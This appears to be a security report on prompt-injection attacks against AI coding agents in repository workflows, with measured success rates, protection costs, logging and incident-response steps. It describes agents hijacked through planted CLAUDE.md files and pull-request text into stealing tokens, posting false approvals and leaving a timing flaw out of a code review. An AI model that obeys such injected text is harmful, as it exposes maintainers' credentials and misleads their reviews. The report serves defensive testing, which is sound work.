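| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

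Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both places, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both instruction files. All three companies have since released newer models, and two attacks per model are too few to predict how the newer models would do.

The same weakness exists on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. The researchers wrote similar Claude Code workflows for both sites, and both instruction-file attacks succeeded in every run. On Hugging Face, an attack through the pull request's description also stole a token, although the same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab.

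In February 2026, an attacker called hackerbot-claw attempted a prompt injection on a real project, ambient-code/platform, by opening a pull request that replaced its CLAUDE.md file. According to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the new file contained instructions for Claude to alter the README, push the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, and did so again when a second pull request disguised the instructions as review guidelines. InfoQ (2026) also reports that Claude recognised the injection immediately.

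The workflow allowed only a few tools, so Claude could not have changed or pushed files even if it had obeyed the injected instructions. But those tools included one for posting comments, so Claude could still have written the false approval.

### What simulated tests got wrong

Testing an agent with simulated tools is much easier than creating a repository for every run. To measure how simulation affects the results, Isbarov and colleagues ported a set of attacks to three simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They compared simulated and live results for 69 channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a job. In live runs, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded.

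| Benchmark | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two benchmarks with the higher agreement detected nothing. Anyone who answered "safe" 69 times without running a test would also have scored 79.7%.

The benchmark missed some attacks because its simulation left out details of GitHub's machines. When a workflow fetches a project's files, the standard checkout action saves the GitHub token in a file on the runner. A hijacked agent can read that file, but the simulated shell has no such file and returns nothing, so the benchmark records a failed attack. The benchmark also raised false alarms where the simulation lacked the real system's protections. A simulated agent could read a token from an environment variable or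 send data to an outside server, but the real sandbox removed the variable and network rules blocked the connection.

These rates don't apply to attacks in general, because the researchers chose cases that simulators were likely to miss. Six of the ten attack tasks relied on things that exist only on a real runner. The researchers also point out that the three benchmarks weren't designed for this purpose. Still, the comparison shows that a good benchmark score doesn't prove a particular workflow is safe.

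*We cannot simulate AI security research*, an essay presenting GitInject, argues that most reported vulnerabilities in agent workflows don't work in practice, including the hundreds that Wang and colleagues found by reading workflow files. The essay is right that finding a possible attack path is weaker evidence than completing an attack. But it gives only a few examples to support "most", and GitInject's live tests confirmed 15 of 23 attempted attacks.

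Simulation is still useful for preparing an attack. GitInject can rebuild a workflow's prompt on the tester's own computer and try a new wording in under five seconds. The researchers then run the promising wordings on GitHub to see whether they work there.

### What the protections cost

Isbarov and colleagues next added protections to the workflows and repeated the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five harmless review tasks under each protection.

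| Protection | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout doesn't store the GitHub token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| No Markdown files in the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| These three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four together | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

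The first protection is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`, which the researchers recommend even for workflows without an agent. With this setting, a workflow that pushes commits will need another way to log in.

The low-cost combination of three protections still allowed two attacks. In one, a pull request description persuaded the reviewer to overlook a flaw. The other used a description of the maximum length to make the model read and write as much as possible, which cost the project up to $1.11 each time.

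The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It also excludes outside contributors, whose work many projects most want help reviewing. The filter alone looks better than all four protections together, but that depends on which attacks were chosen. The filter wouldn't stop an instruction file that someone had already merged, or a stranger's text that a trusted person gives to the agent. The differences in usefulness are also rough, because there were only five harmless tasks and each counts for 20 percentage points.

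### Why wrong reviews survive tool limits

Four of the nine attacks were meant to make the agent miss a flaw in the code. The pull request added a module that protects a website's forms by checking a secret token. The module's token comparison took slightly longer when more characters matched, which can help an attacker guess the token by measuring response times.

The reviewer, Claude, read a planted CLAUDE.md file stating that a separate security team handled such comparisons. Claude followed the instruction and left the flaw out of its review. When the researchers ran the same review without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

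The attack succeeds when a sentence is missing from a comment, so removing the agent's access to a shell, secrets or the network does not prevent it. Removing the agent's ability to merge prevents an automatic merge, but all four misleading reviews still appeared when this was tested. A maintainer who reads one may check the code less carefully than they would with no review.

Removing Markdown files stopped the three versions of the attack that used an instruction file. The fourth put its false explanation in the pull request's description, which couldn't be removed because a reviewer needs to read it. For code that handles logins, payments or permissions, a person should therefore review the change without relying on the agent's verdict.

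Agents also accept instructions in formats other than Markdown. Google's agent loads custom commands from another file type, and providers keep adding more. *Security*, Anthropic's documentation for its action, recommends putting the project's own branch in the main folder and the contributor's files in a subfolder. This layout avoids having to list every dangerous file name, but it needs its own test because Claude Code can also load CLAUDE.md files from subfolders.

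### How much a clean result proves

If an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%. Isbarov and colleagues calculate this with a method called the Wilson interval. For n runs with no successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

With n = 5, the limit is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that works 43.4% of the time would fail five times in a row in about one of every 17 five-run tests, so that result would not be surprising. Twenty clean runs lower the limit to 16%, and 100 lower it to 3.7%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 380 runs, which would cost around $163 at the 43 cents per run in GitHub's triage example.

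That money seems better spent on a few repeats of many different attacks than on 380 repeats of one text. On GitHub, every attack in the study worked either five times out of five or not at all, so more repeats would probably have added little. The only mixed result was on Hugging Face, where one attack worked once in five runs, so a single run could easily have missed it.

The researchers also had a model paraphrase two attacks ten times each and tested every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions succeeded when placed in an instruction file and failed when placed in a pull request's description. These failures don't show that text in ordinary GitHub fields is now fairly safe.

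Khan tested a hostile issue title on a copy of Cline's repository, and it worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in every attempt. Isbarov and colleagues tested Anthropic's example triage workflow, which also let anyone start the agent and put no limit on its tools. But their attacks, which were in the issue's body, failed on all three Claude models they tried.

Khan tested Opus 4.5, which GitInject did not, and put the injection in the title rather than the body. One of GitInject's failed attacks asked the agent to encode a token and post it as part of a supposed audit, which is an unusual task for a triage agent. Khan's attack asked it to install a missing package, which developers routinely do. The difference in requests probably mattered most, though nobody has tested these differences separately.

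Paraphrasing wouldn't have revealed this, because every paraphrase keeps the same goal. A tester should therefore include instructions that look like normal work for the agent, such as installing a dependency, running the tests or opening a related issue. Even a varied set of instructions can't replace an attacker who keeps adapting.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, agent version and permissions tested. The test should be repeated whenever any of these changes or someone adds a workflow that reacts to the agent's output. A monthly run can also catch unannounced changes.

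Before version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action read a list of tool servers from the contributor's branch and enabled all of them. A stranger could use that list to run code on the machine without influencing the model. Version 1.0.74 first restores the list from the project's own branch, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) warns that projects pinned to an older version keep the flaw until they update.

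A fix can also be incomplete. Anthropic's action had started restoring the main CLAUDE.md file too, but in April a developer called mahangu (2026) pointed out that it didn't restore CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, and proposed a change to cover them. A test that plants a CLAUDE.md file only in the main folder would have missed the gap.

Updates can also break legitimate tasks. Google's agent used to trust a project's configuration automatically when it ran unattended. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* describes a change to that behaviour that may affect existing workflows, and GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April. Maintainers who update should rerun the harmless tasks as well as the attacks.

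To compare results over time, a tester needs to record the exact model and software versions, who could start the workflow, what the agent could see, which credentials it held and the exact hostile text. The GitInject essay recommends that researchers publish the same details, along with failed attempts and what stopped them.

### Logs to keep

After release, the maintainers need enough information to reconstruct a run that they didn't watch. For each run, they should keep:

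- the event that started it and the account responsible;
- the raw text the agent read, as it was at that moment;
- the versions of the workflow, the agent and the model;
- every tool call and its result;
- the writes the agent proposed and the ones that went through;
- network connections, running time and cost.

The text needs saving because an attacker can edit it later, as Cline's attacker did.

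An unusually long running time is a warning sign that is easy to check for. In hackerbot-claw's attack on a Microsoft repository, a step that should have taken milliseconds took two minutes and 38 seconds, according to Sharma. Unexplained failures are also worth investigating. Khan noticed the signs of a poisoned cache at Cline because a routine clean-up step had failed without printing anything.

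The full records belong in private storage because the agent's output can contain credentials, and anyone can read the logs of a public repository. Claude Code Action hides the full output by default for this reason, but turning on GitHub's debug mode also turns on the full output. In the ambient-code case, Claude's reasoning was hidden in the log but appeared in the run's public summary, which helped investigators. However, RyotaK had used the same kind of summary to extract a token.

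The record of the automation's activity should also be kept outside the repository. When hackerbot-claw took over the repository of the scanner Trivy, the project went offline, and its run history and pull requests disappeared from public view.

### After a suspected hijack

The first hour matters most if the run could reach a publishing token, because a thief can use a stolen token after the workflow has stopped. A reasonable order is:

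1. Disable the workflow and cancel any runs in progress.
2. Revoke every credential the run could have reached, including those of other workflows that share its cache.
3. Try each old credential on a harmless request and confirm that the service refuses it.
4. Copy the logs, the issue and any suspicious cache entries, then delete the caches.
5. Look for unexpected commits, branches, tags, accounts and releases.
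6. Repeat the attack in a disposable repository, fix the workflow and add the attack to the regular tests.

If several people are available, one of them should copy the evidence while another revokes the credentials.

Cline skipped the third step and didn't notice that the stolen token still worked. Cline now tests the credential itself or compares its fingerprint with the one it meant to revoke. If the only copy is a GitHub secret, the maintainers have to run the test before replacing the secret, because GitHub won't display the old value.

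For the fifth step, Cline matched every version of its editor extension to a tag in its repository and a recorded workflow run. It also unpacked its npm packages and compared each file with the source code. On 11 February, Cline correctly told Khan that nobody had published an unauthorised release up to 9 February, but one appeared on 17 February.
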